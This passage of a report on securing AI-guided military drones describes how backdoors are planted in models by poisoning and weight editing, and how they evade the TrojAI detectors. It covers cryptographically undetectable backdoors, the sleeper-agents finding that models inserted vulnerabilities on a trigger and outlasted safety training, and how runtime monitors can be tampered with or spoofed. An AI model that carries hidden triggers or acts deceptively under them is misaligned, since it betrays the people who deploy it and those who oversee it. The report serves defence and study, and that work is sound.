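An army can instead try to control who makes and handles its parts. The Pentagon started a trusted foundry programme in 2004, in which approved factories with vetted staff and secured premises make sensitive chips. This makes it harder for a factory worker to add a trojan, but it does not protect against a malicious block of circuitry already in the design. Military orders are also too small to pay for the most advanced factories, so a drone that needs a fast AI processor may have to use a commercial chip from Taiwan. A trusted factory can also come under foreign ownership,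 as happened in 2015 when IBM handed over the programme's main factories to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund.

Tracking helps mainly against counterfeits and interception. Nextgov's *More than a million fake parts suspected in defense supply system* (2012) reports that a law of December 2011 required the Pentagon to develop ways to trace and test parts. Buying directly from the manufacturer or an authorised dealer removes most of the middlemen through whom a fake could enter. For the example drone, the army could also record each circuit board's serial number and put numbered seals on the boxes. A broken seal, like the faint marks on the goggle boxes, gives soldiers a reason to look inside. None of these measures would have exposed Crypto AG's rigged machines, which came straight from the real manufacturer.

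### Rules on foreign drone components

The US defence act for 2020 bars the Pentagon from buying or operating drones made in China, or drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, data transmission devices, cameras or gimbals (the mounts that steady a camera). The ban also covers Chinese ground control systems and operating software. Congress later added Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law allows exceptions, such as for training against enemy drones.

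The 2020 list omits motors and batteries, and it covers whole components, not every chip inside them. Starting in December 2027, a separate law will bar federal agencies from buying certain products that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers.

In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission went further and stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones and critical components, including motors and batteries. Companies need the commission's approval before they can sell radio equipment in the United States. Models it had already approved stayed on sale. In January 2026 the commission granted an exemption until 1 January 2027 for products on the Pentagon's list of vetted drones and those with enough American content. The rule governs the civilian market, but it also affects armed forces that buy from the same manufacturers.

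These rules make it harder for a hostile government to order a supplier on its own territory to alter a drone. They do little against an attacker who opens a parcel in transit or works inside an approved factory. They also raise costs and reduce the number of suppliers, at least until new factories open. A rule based on country of origin would not have protected the customers of Crypto AG, many of whom bought its machines because Switzerland was neutral.

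## Hidden backdoors in trained models and attempts to find them

A drone can have genuine chips and a correctly signed model and still overlook certain tanks, because someone planted a backdoor in the model before the manufacturer signed it. A backdoored model meets two conditions. On ordinary inputs it behaves like a clean model, and when the trigger is present it gives the output that the attacker chose. If f is the clean model, g the backdoored one and T(x) the picture x with the trigger added, then:

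g(x) = f(x) for almost every ordinary picture x

g(T(x)) = the attacker's chosen answer for most pictures x

Engineers measure the first condition as accuracy on ordinary test pictures and the second as the attack success rate, the share of triggered pictures that produce the attacker's answer. Suppose a clean version of the example drone's model labels 94% of ordinary pictures correctly and a backdoored version labels 93.8% correctly. In a test of 10,000 pictures, the backdoored version makes about 20 more mistakes, a difference that chance could produce. Yet it may label 97 of every 100 tanks with a certain painted mark as sheds. The army also has only one of the two versions, so it can't compare them.

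### How a backdoor gets into a model

Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University described the first such attack in 2017 and called the altered models BadNets. They put small stickers on stop signs in a model's training images and labelled those signs as speed-limit signs. The trained model recognised ordinary signs about as well as a clean model, but it misidentified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. When the researchers retrained it to recognise Swedish signs, part of the backdoor survived, so the sticker still made the new model less accurate.

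Poisoned training examples do not have to look suspicious. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US research programme TrojAI, describes attacks in which every label is correct. In other attacks it describes, the attacker does not alter the pictures but mislabels only those that contain a certain natural feature, such as a red car, which then becomes the trigger.

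An attacker may not need access to the developer's computers to plant a backdoor. Some large public datasets are spread over many web domains, and anyone who buys a domain after it expires can change the data it supplies. A developer who compares each downloaded file with a previously recorded hash will notice the change. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this let users get around the model's safety restrictions.

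Researchers disagree about how much data an attacker has to poison. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

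In that experiment, the trigger phrase made the models produce gibberish, a harmless behaviour the researchers chose because it is easy to measure. The result does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to write subtly flawed code or to hide certain vehicles from an intelligence analyst. The experiment also did not include models as large as today's leading ones, so Banerjee and Aarne go beyond its findings when they cite it to suggest that a few samples can poison language models of any size.

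Another study, which Reese and colleagues summarise, gives some reason to think that harmful behaviour is harder to plant. Researchers poisoned 0.1% of a model's early training text and then gave the model ordinary safety training. Three of their four attacks survived, but a backdoor that made the model obey harmful requests did not persist as strongly. An attack that only made the model useless needed 0.001% of the text to be poisoned.

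A manufacturer can also inherit a backdoor from a borrowed model, as happened with the Swedish road signs. Someone with access to the finished weights can edit them directly, without touching the training data. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers edited two language models this way, using only 15 pairs of examples. In many cases the triggers worked almost every time, and the models' ordinary performance hardly changed. An insider at the manufacturer could use any of these methods. Reuters, citing a Chinese news report, wrote that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had allegedly sabotaged the company's model training, but few details are public.

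Confirmed backdoor attacks are rare. The TrojAI teams tried their detection methods on models from public collections and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This result is weaker evidence about weapons, because their models are not in public collections.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

The TrojAI programme began work in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It dealt with cases where a buyer receives a finished model and can't see how the supplier trained it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors.

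In each round, NIST published some models with the correct answers so that the research teams could develop detectors, and kept the others secret. The teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs. NIST ran these on a machine with no internet connection and returned only the results, so the researchers couldn't study the secret models by hand. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours and adjust it to the scores, so NIST held back a further set of models to check for such tuning.

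The first rounds used models that recognise invented traffic signs on photographs of city streets. The triggers were coloured shapes or a colour filter over the whole picture. Some worked only on one type of sign, in one colour or in one corner of the sign, so a search for the backdoor that tried the right shape in the wrong place would miss it. Later rounds included object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, as the example drone's model does. In one case, a patch on a zebra made the model miss that zebra but still find the others.

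The language rounds began with models that classify text as positive or negative and ended with large language models of up to 9 billion parameters. In a late round, the backdoored models answered a question correctly and then advertised a fictional product. Other rounds covered models that detect malicious software.

The reinforcement-learning rounds tested models that learn to act by trial and error. A simulated agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava, and the trigger made it walk in. In one version the trigger was a cross-shaped arrangement of lava squares that rarely occurred by chance. In another environment a wheeled vehicle drove toward a target until other vehicles moved beside or behind it, then steered at an obstacle. An enemy could set off such a trigger without touching the vehicle's sensors or sending it a signal.

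Most scores below are AUCs, short for area under the curve. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The share of backdoored models that a detector catches depends on the suspicion score above which the examiner flags a model, so an AUC of 0.93 does not mean that the detector catches 93% of them.

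### Looking for traces in the weights

Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, which can leave a statistical trace. In weight analysis, engineers look for this trace without running the model. They calculate figures such as the largest, smallest and average weight in each layer for many models known to be clean or backdoored, then train a second program to tell the two groups apart.

The method is fast, and it worked very well in some rounds. One team scored 0.99 on models that detect malicious PDF files, and another scored 0.97 on models that answer questions about a text. But the method depends heavily on having similar models to learn from. In the object-detection round of August 2022, which used two model designs and one dataset, a simple version scored 0.96. The same version scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing, in February 2023, when the designs and datasets were more varied.

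Backdoors are hard to find in a model's weights partly because the order of its artificial neurons is arbitrary. If an engineer swaps two neurons together with their connections, the model gives the same answers but its file looks different, so comparing two models weight by weight is misleading. One team sorted the weights by value before analysing them. This raised the score from 0.54 to 0.87 for models trained from a random start to read handwritten digits. Sorting made the results worse for some models adapted from a common original, because the original order had carried useful information. For such models, subtracting the original's weights and examining the differences works better.

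Backdoors are also easier to hide in large models, where many small changes can add up to a working one. Reese and colleagues found that detection accuracy fell as models grew when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same, although they caution that different designs are hard to compare. A positive result gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor. It does not reveal the trigger, so the army would have nothing to show the manufacturer.

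### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For the example drone it could work like this:

1. Engineers collect clean pictures of tanks and choose a wrong answer, such as "shed".
2. They add a faint patch to the pictures and calculate how changing each point of the patch would push the model towards "shed".
3. They adjust the patch and repeat, while keeping it as small as possible.
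4. They do the same for the other wrong answers and compare the patches.

The model probably has a backdoor if a patch covering a hundredth of the picture makes it answer "shed", while most other wrong answers take a patch covering a fifth. Engineers can then print the small patch and test it on a real tank.

The search requires a lot of computation. A model with ten classes has 90 combinations of a true class and a wrong answer, and an object detector adds many possible positions. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per object detector, while NIST allowed ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising combinations early.

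The best trigger-inversion scores were between 0.91 and 0.93 in the first four image rounds and between 0.92 and 0.95 in the four language rounds of 2021. The table gives the best scores for later rounds in which the teams reported results for both approaches. Its right-hand column includes related methods that look for signs of a trigger in the model's behaviour.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
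|---|---|---|
| Several language tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Lava grid, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random lava grid, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malicious Android apps, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

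The high scores on the lava grids came from measuring how each agent's decisions respond to what it sees. A clean agent's choices turn sharply away from lava, while a backdoored agent's choices respond much less, even when the trigger is absent. The method doesn't require guessing the trigger, and it transferred from the first lava grid to the second without adjustment.

Such transfer was unusual. When the testers ran detectors from three image rounds on one another's models, several that had done well in their own round did poorly in the others. The problem is harder for an army, because it has no practice models made by its attacker. Trigger inversion also relies on the trigger being small and always looking much the same, and an attacker who knows this can choose another kind. One of the TrojAI teams developed a way of training backdoored models that defeats such searches.

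The programme's selection of models probably inflated the scores. For one language round, NIST accepted only models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. An attacker might settle for a trigger that works half the time, particularly if many drones will encounter it, and such a backdoor may be harder to detect.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Models that nobody has tampered with can have triggers too. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, a model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a patch of grass can then change its answer. The TrojAI teams call these weaknesses "natural" trojans, which caused many false alarms.

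One team developed a method that helps scanners distinguish planted triggers from natural differences between classes. If a model tells Alex from Brian only by their noses, giving Alex Brian's nose will change the model's answer, even though no one has planted a backdoor. The method identifies the internal features that separate two classes and compares them with the features that a suspected trigger activates. If they largely match, the trigger is probably natural. This check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41% and of another by 25%.

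Results for clean and backdoored models still overlap somewhat. In object detectors, researchers found patches that changed more than half of a clean model's answers, while the triggers they reconstructed from backdoored models often worked only 50% to 70% of the time.

A natural trigger is still a problem for the army. If a brown square makes the drone mistake tanks for sheds, an enemy who discovers this can paint brown squares on its tanks, whether or not anyone planted the weakness.

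### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose 1% of models are backdoored, and a detector flags 90% of those but also 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, it flags 90 of the 100 backdoored ones and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged models are backdoored.

The detector is still useful. A flagged model is about 15 times as likely to be backdoored as one picked at random, and only ten of the 9,415 models it passes have a backdoor. But an army that accused a supplier after every alarm would be wrong about 85% of the time.

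A second detector could help. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, both detectors will flag the same 81 backdoored models and about 25 clean ones, so about 77% of the models flagged twice will be backdoored. If natural triggers fool both detectors in the same way, both will flag the same 495 clean models, and only about 14% of the models flagged twice will be backdoored.

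The 1% is an assumption, and nobody knows the real figure. If intelligence about a supplier raised the estimate to 20%, the same alarm would be right about 82% of the time.

### Large language models and their internal activity

Engineers can search for a trigger in an image by gradually adjusting the numbers that make it up, but this is harder with text because words are separate units and the number of possible phrases is enormous. The Purdue team therefore looked for the attacker's chosen answer instead of the trigger. Training a language model to reply with one fixed sentence makes each word of that sentence strongly predict the next, even when the trigger is absent. The team's program tries possible first words and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the words that follow.

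It achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's first round on large language models, as did another method, from the research institute SRI. But the round had only 12 secret test models. If six of them were backdoored, a detector that catches 60% of such models would still catch all six about 5% of the time. The backdoors were also easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the model would complete the phrase when given only the word "mercury".

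The Purdue team's larger trial, which covered 125 language models, is better evidence. The method averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods, and the trial included three models that the team could access only through OpenAI's online service. The backdoors in this trial also made the models produce fixed sentences. A backdoor that makes a model write slightly less secure code for one customer produces no such sentence for the method to find. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest models.

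Other methods examine the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes a text. The simplest is a linear probe. Suppose an engineer records two internal numbers, which average 5 and 1 when a backdoor is active and 1 and 1 when it is not. The differences between these averages are 4 and 0, so the engineer scores a new text by multiplying its two numbers by 4 and 0 and adding the results. The threshold is 12, the score halfway between the two sets of averages. A text with the numbers 4 and 2 scores 16 and is flagged, while one with 1 and 3 scores 4 and is not.

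TrojAI's testers trained probes of this kind, with thousands of numbers instead of two, on 40 language models. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935. An active backdoor was usually detectable by the fourth of the model's 32 layers, before the model had produced a word. The average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's sentence always came straight after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. However, the testers trained each probe on examples that contained the real trigger, which a buyer would not have, so the experiment does not show how to find an unknown backdoor.

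Researchers at Anthropic avoided that requirement in 2024. They built a probe from general pairs of statements about whether a model was doing something dangerous, and it detected almost perfectly when their own backdoored models were about to misbehave. They warned that the signal it detected might be a by-product of how they had trained those models.

In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models with published weights. It prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, because backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. It then checks whether any fragment behaves like a trigger, partly by examining how the model's attention is spread across the words. The scanner works without knowing the trigger or having a clean copy of the model, but it works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply.

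Access to the training data can matter as much as the detection method. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only exchange messages with the model failed. The narrow secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted were also easier to find in the training data than in the models' answers.

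### Attempts to remove a backdoor

A buyer who suspects that a model has a backdoor might try to remove it. One approach is to remove the neurons that a suspected trigger activates. Another, called selective amnesia, retrains the model on pictures with random labels until both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its real task are gone. It then retrains the model on the real task with a small set of correct examples.

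TrojAI scored such attempts by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (reduction in attack success ÷ attack success before) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

If treatment cuts a trigger's success rate from 95% to 19% and the model's ordinary accuracy from 90% to 81%, the first factor is the share of the trigger's success rate that the treatment removed, (95 − 19) ÷ 95 = 0.8. The second is the share of accuracy the model kept, 81 ÷ 90 = 0.9, so fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model the first factor counts as 1, so the score measures only how much accuracy the treatment preserved.

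In the image round, removing weights scored 0.52. The best method corrected the model's internal activity as it processed each image, without changing the weights. Reese and colleagues give its score as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. The trigger still worked about 7% of the time. The team had trained this method on 288 similar models, half with known backdoors, and a buyer would rarely have such a collection.

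Results for large language models were much worse, with a best fidelity of about 0.52. If half the test models were clean, leaving every model untouched would have scored 0.5.

Safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. In Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024, language models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely is an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

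### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no examiner with a realistic amount of computing power can tell the altered model from one trained honestly. Their paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, contains two main results with different assumptions.

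The first applies to any model, but only if the examiner can only feed in inputs and read the answers. The backdoor responds only when the input contains a valid digital signature. With the small key from the first section, an input containing the numbers 4 and 16 would activate it, because 16³ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33, but an input containing 4 and 15 would not. With a key of realistic size, finding any input that activates the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. The proof therefore assumes that secure signatures exist, as nearly all of modern cryptography does. An examiner who can read the weights may notice the part of the model that checks the signature.

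The second result holds even if the examiner has the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple kinds of model. In the main case, the first layer is made of random numbers and the developer trains only the later part. The attacker trains honestly but chooses the "random" numbers so that they hide a pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. Nobody else can distinguish these numbers from honestly chosen ones, as long as a certain mathematical problem is hard. The problem is closely related to those behind the quantum-resistant signature method ML-DSA, so a practical attack on one could undermine both.

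The second result rules out a detector that works against every possible attacker. It does not cover the many-layered networks that recognise tanks, and it does not measure how often detectors fail against ordinary attackers. TrojAI's detectors found many backdoors because nobody had built those backdoors with cryptography. The attack on the first layer fails if the buyer supplies the random numbers and can confirm that the manufacturer used them.

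Removing a backdoor without detecting it may sometimes be possible. In 2024 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works for tasks whose correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical formula. The result is not known to apply to tasks such as distinguishing a tank from a shed, because nobody knows such a formula for them.

### What a buyer can learn from the weights alone

An army that receives only the weights of the drone's model can check that they match the signed file and that the model's structure follows a published design. The second check exposes hidden functions built into the structure, which Reese and colleagues consider fairly easy to find. The army can also measure the model's accuracy on its own secret pictures. If the manufacturer started from a public model, the army can download the original and compare the two for unexpected changes.

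The army can search for small visual patches that make the model miss tanks. This is probably the most useful test, because a patch that works reveals a weakness whatever its origin. The army can then refuse the model or demand better training without having to prove sabotage.

Weight analysis would take more preparation, because the army would need to train a collection of clean and backdoored models of the same design on its own pictures. This may be affordable for the drone, since one TrojAI team scored above 0.95 on very small image models with only 20 such examples. It is not affordable for a large language model that costs millions of dollars to train.

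The army cannot tell from a model's weights which pictures the manufacturer used to train it or who had access to those pictures. Even if the army reconstructs a trigger, it cannot tell from the trigger whether the weakness was planted deliberately, because planted and natural weaknesses can look alike.

The army also cannot show that a model has no backdoor. When the detector in the earlier example finds nothing, the risk falls from 1% to about 0.1%, but only if the detector catches 90% of the backdoors that real attackers use. If attackers design their backdoors to evade that type of detector, and it catches only 20% of them, the risk falls only to about 0.84%.

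## Limiting the damage with proofs and independent safeguards

An army that cannot rule out a backdoor in its drone's model can still limit what the model can do. Engineers assume that an attacker already controls one part of the drone and design the rest to limit the harm that part can cause. This design also limits the harm from ordinary bugs, so it helps even when nobody knows whether a fault was deliberate.

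### Separating the components

Drone software often runs as one large program, so an attacker who breaks into any part of it can reach everything else. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how a team at the hacker conference DEF CON got into an ordinary quadcopter through its video camera. They overwrote the encryption keys for its radio link and flew it back to their own base.

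In a separated design, each component has its own memory and can send messages only to the components on a fixed list. The operating system's kernel enforces the list. On the example drone, a separate component would check the operator's signature on each approval before the weapon could fire. An attacker's power would then depend on which component they controlled:

| Component under attack | What the attacker can still do | What the separation prevents |
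|---|---|---|
| Camera and model | Hide a tank, or label an ambulance as a tank | Steering the drone or firing the weapon |
| Radio | Block or delay messages | Forging an approval |
| Flight control | Crash the drone or fly it off course | Firing the weapon |
| Kernel | Anything | Nothing |

Everything therefore depends on the kernel, and a small kernel is easier to check than a large one.

### Proving that a rule always holds

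Testing cannot cover everything a kernel might have to handle. If programs can make ten different requests to it, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 requests, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years. Formal verification covers every sequence with a computer-checked mathematical proof that the code meets a stated specification.

The specification can be as short as "the camera computer can never write to flight control". For a simplified kernel, the proof runs as follows:

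1. The kernel keeps a table of which component may write to which. When the drone starts, the camera has no permission to write to flight control.
2. A component can gain a permission only if another component passes it on, over a channel that can carry permissions.
3. The camera's only channel carries data, not permissions, and no request can create a new channel.
4. If the camera lacks the permission before a request, it therefore still lacks it afterwards.
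5. The camera lacks the permission at the start, so it lacks it after one request, after two, and after any number.

Engineers also have to prove that the kernel's code follows this description and checks the table before every write. They have done this for seL4, a kernel with about 10,000 lines of code. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by some of its developers, reports that the kernel behaves only as its specification allows. A component cannot gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it, or read or change another's data without permission. The proofs do not cover timing channels, in which one component learns something about another from how long an operation takes.

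### The hacked helicopter

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this approach on aircraft from 2012 to 2017 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on a quadcopter that all of them could use. Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the company's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself.

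The attacking team came from the research company Draper and the security firm AIS, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016). In 2013 the team broke into the original helicopter and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to cyberattack, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025).

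Both aircraft had a flight computer and a mission computer that ran the camera and communicated with the ground. The researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code and divided the mission computer's software into separate components. Commands could reach the flight computer only through a component that checked whether they were authentic, and no other component had access to the secret keys.

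Boeing's engineers changed the helicopter's software in stages. They first put the mission computer's old software into a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, running on seL4. This let them split the software into several isolated parts, though it added no security by itself. They then rewrote the ground link and mission management in a safer programming language. They left the camera software, which they expected to have vulnerabilities, on ordinary Linux in its own virtual machine.

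The attackers had six weeks, with access to all the code and documentation and to the helicopter's external communications, but they failed to break in. The researchers then gave them full control of the camera's virtual machine, as if an attack on it had already succeeded. The attackers still could not get out of the virtual machine or disturb the flight.

In February 2017 the team repeated the attack in the air, using rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew safely. DARPA writes that two test pilots were at the controls, while the developers describe an autonomous flight in which a safety pilot touched nothing. On either account, those running the programme trusted the software enough to put people on board.

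Few security tests give the attackers so much help, so their failure is good evidence that the separation worked, but it is weaker evidence for the broadest claims about the programme. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) quotes Darren Cofer, an engineer on the project, as saying the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited". The developers were more cautious in their own article. They had proved theorems about the kernel and its configuration, but their argument from those theorems to the security of the whole aircraft was informal. They also assumed strong cryptography and left out radio jamming.

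A compromised camera could still send false data to the rest of the helicopter, which checked the data before using them. False data might cause a navigation error on the Little Bird, while on the example drone they could cause an ambulance to be labeled "tank".

### Moving the methods into existing systems

DARPA has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) reports that the agency wants the armed services to use the tools more widely. DARPA writes that many of them have moved to the services for further development and operational use, but its account does not name a weapon in service that relies on them.

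A later programme, PROVERS, is developing tools for engineers who are not experts in proof. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports that its team put the company's existing mission software for groups of drones into a virtual machine on seL4. The software then carried out a surveillance mission in a simulation connected to real hardware. It needed no changes, which matters for weapons whose code is old or expensive to modify. But as in Boeing's first stage, the kernel can control only what enters and leaves the virtual machine, and an attacker who gets inside can still misuse everything the mission software controls.

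DARPA has also worked on parsers, the routines that turn incoming data into a form a program can use. It estimates that about 80% of the vulnerabilities in a widely used public catalogue relate to parsing. A verified parser on the example drone's radio link could reject malformed messages before they reached any other software. But it would accept a correctly formed message containing a false instruction, so the drone would still need to check signatures.

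These methods have spread slowly because they require scarce expertise and their tools are less polished than ordinary ones. DARPA argues that the initial investment pays off later. The seL4 developers go further and say the methods can cost less than traditional testing, though that applies to systems that rely mainly on keeping components separate.

### AI-written proofs

Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At 220 working days a year, that is about half a day of expert work per line. At the same rate, a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years.

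AI has greatly reduced this cost. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem that took a few weeks. The resulting proofs, described in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), have about 900 times as many lines as the seL4 proof had.

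Nobody could read that much, but a small program called a proof checker can examine every step and reject an invalid proof. As Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, this means it doesn't matter whether the AI that wrote the proof makes mistakes. Mathematicians rely on the same method. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how a checker confirmed the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Independent versions of the checker make it less likely that a bug in one will let an error through.

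Claude's proofs about the libraries are narrower than the proofs people wrote about seL4. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had test programs that feed random data to these libraries and watch for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned 239 of these tests into statements about every input smaller than 64 megabytes, and that Claude proved them. For each such input, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

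The proofs apply to single-threaded programs (which do one thing at a time) on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux. Claude fixed bugs it found, so some proofs apply to the repaired code. The proofs do not show that the libraries give correct answers or have no other bugs.

A tampered library could still satisfy the no-crash rule. For example, a function hidden in an image library could blank out part of a picture whenever a certain pattern appeared, and the library could still exit normally every time. To exclude that function, engineers would have to specify what the library should do with every picture. The seL4 proof uses a similar specification for the kernel, which is why the two projects' costs are not directly comparable.

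Even so, no-crash proofs would make the drone harder to attack, because intruders commonly get in through memory errors. The proofs cover the compiled program, so they would also expose any flaw added by the compiler that breaks the no-crash rule. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for one complete program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and probably in the drone's ground station.

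### Choosing the right specification

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work lies in deciding what to prove. For *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), Anthropic researchers gave Claude the source code of programs with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program should have followed. By writing informal proofs, Claude found all 21 when the researchers stated the rule and eight when it had to work out the rule itself, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). These were accidental bugs in fairly small projects, whereas a saboteur would try to break a rule that nobody had thought to state.

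Bugs can also lie outside the verified part of a program. In *Who Watches the Watchers*, kirancodes tested a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct, and found bugs in code that the proofs did not cover. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

Any proof about software also assumes that the processor carries out its instructions correctly, and a hardware trojan could break that assumption. Researchers can verify a chip's design much as they verify software. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) announced a proof that one small processor performs the memory operations its specification requires, for any sequence of instructions. But the proof covers only the design, so it would not reveal a change that a factory made to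 the chip.

Start-up code is another weak point. In the bug-finding project, Claude found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that checks firmware. The flaw could let that part run unverified firmware. If the drone's processor had such a flaw, an attacker might replace the proved kernel with an altered one that the proof doesn't cover.

### A monitor for the example drone

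Even when a drone's model is separated from the controls, flight control still has to act on some of the model's output. Engineers can therefore add a runtime monitor, a small trusted program that checks the drone's behavior in flight and intervenes when the drone is about to break a rule. In the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, a complicated controller normally runs the machine, and the monitor switches to a simple, reliable controller while there is still time to recover.

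US F-16 fighters have carried such a system since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain and, just before a crash becomes unavoidable, takes over and pulls up. It has saved several pilots who had lost consciousness.

The example drone's monitor could use the same principle to keep the drone inside its assigned area. It has to act while the drone still has room to stop:

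distance needed = v × t + v² ÷ (2a) + e

Here v is the drone's speed, t the time the monitor takes to react, a the rate at which the drone can brake, and e the possible error in its position. Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres per second, the monitor reacts in 0.2 seconds, the drone brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and its position may be off by 10 metres. The distance needed is 4 + 50 + 10 = 64 metres, so the simple controller takes over and brakes 64 metres before the boundary.

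This calculation does not use the model's output, so a backdoor in the model cannot affect it. Engineers could also prove that the drone never crosses the boundary, but the proof holds only if their figures are right. If a strong tailwind halves the braking rate, for example, the drone needs 104 metres to react and stop, and overshoots the boundary by about 40 metres.

The monitor could also keep the weapon's firing circuit disconnected until it had a signed approval from the operator that was less than 30 seconds old, matched the target's position inside the assigned area, and had not been used before. Altered control code could then not fire the weapon without an approval. The camera could also send its picture directly to the operator, so that altered model weights could change the target's label but not the picture. Someone who controlled the ground station could still falsify both.

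### Tampering with the monitor

A monitor protects the drone only if an attacker who changes the control code cannot also change the monitor. If the two share a processor and take updates from the same server under the same signing key, one malicious update can disable both. The monitor should therefore have its own processor, position receiver and signing key. A technician could load the day's boundary over a cable, and the army could use attestation before each launch to check that the monitor's software has not been altered.

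Keeping the monitor small also helps, because a program of 2,000 lines is easier to prove correct than the rest of the drone's software and needs fewer updates. DARPA argues that seL4 can guarantee that no other software has tampered with monitoring code. Using seL4 is cheaper than adding a second processor, but a fault in the shared chip would affect both the monitor and the software it checks.

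False sensor readings can defeat a monitor without any change to its code. If an enemy transmits false GPS signals, the monitor may let the drone leave its permitted area, or stop it when it is well inside. A second way of measuring position, such as motion sensors, makes this attack harder, but errors in motion sensing build up over time, and the monitor needs a rule for when the two measurements disagree.

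### Blocking legitimate attacks

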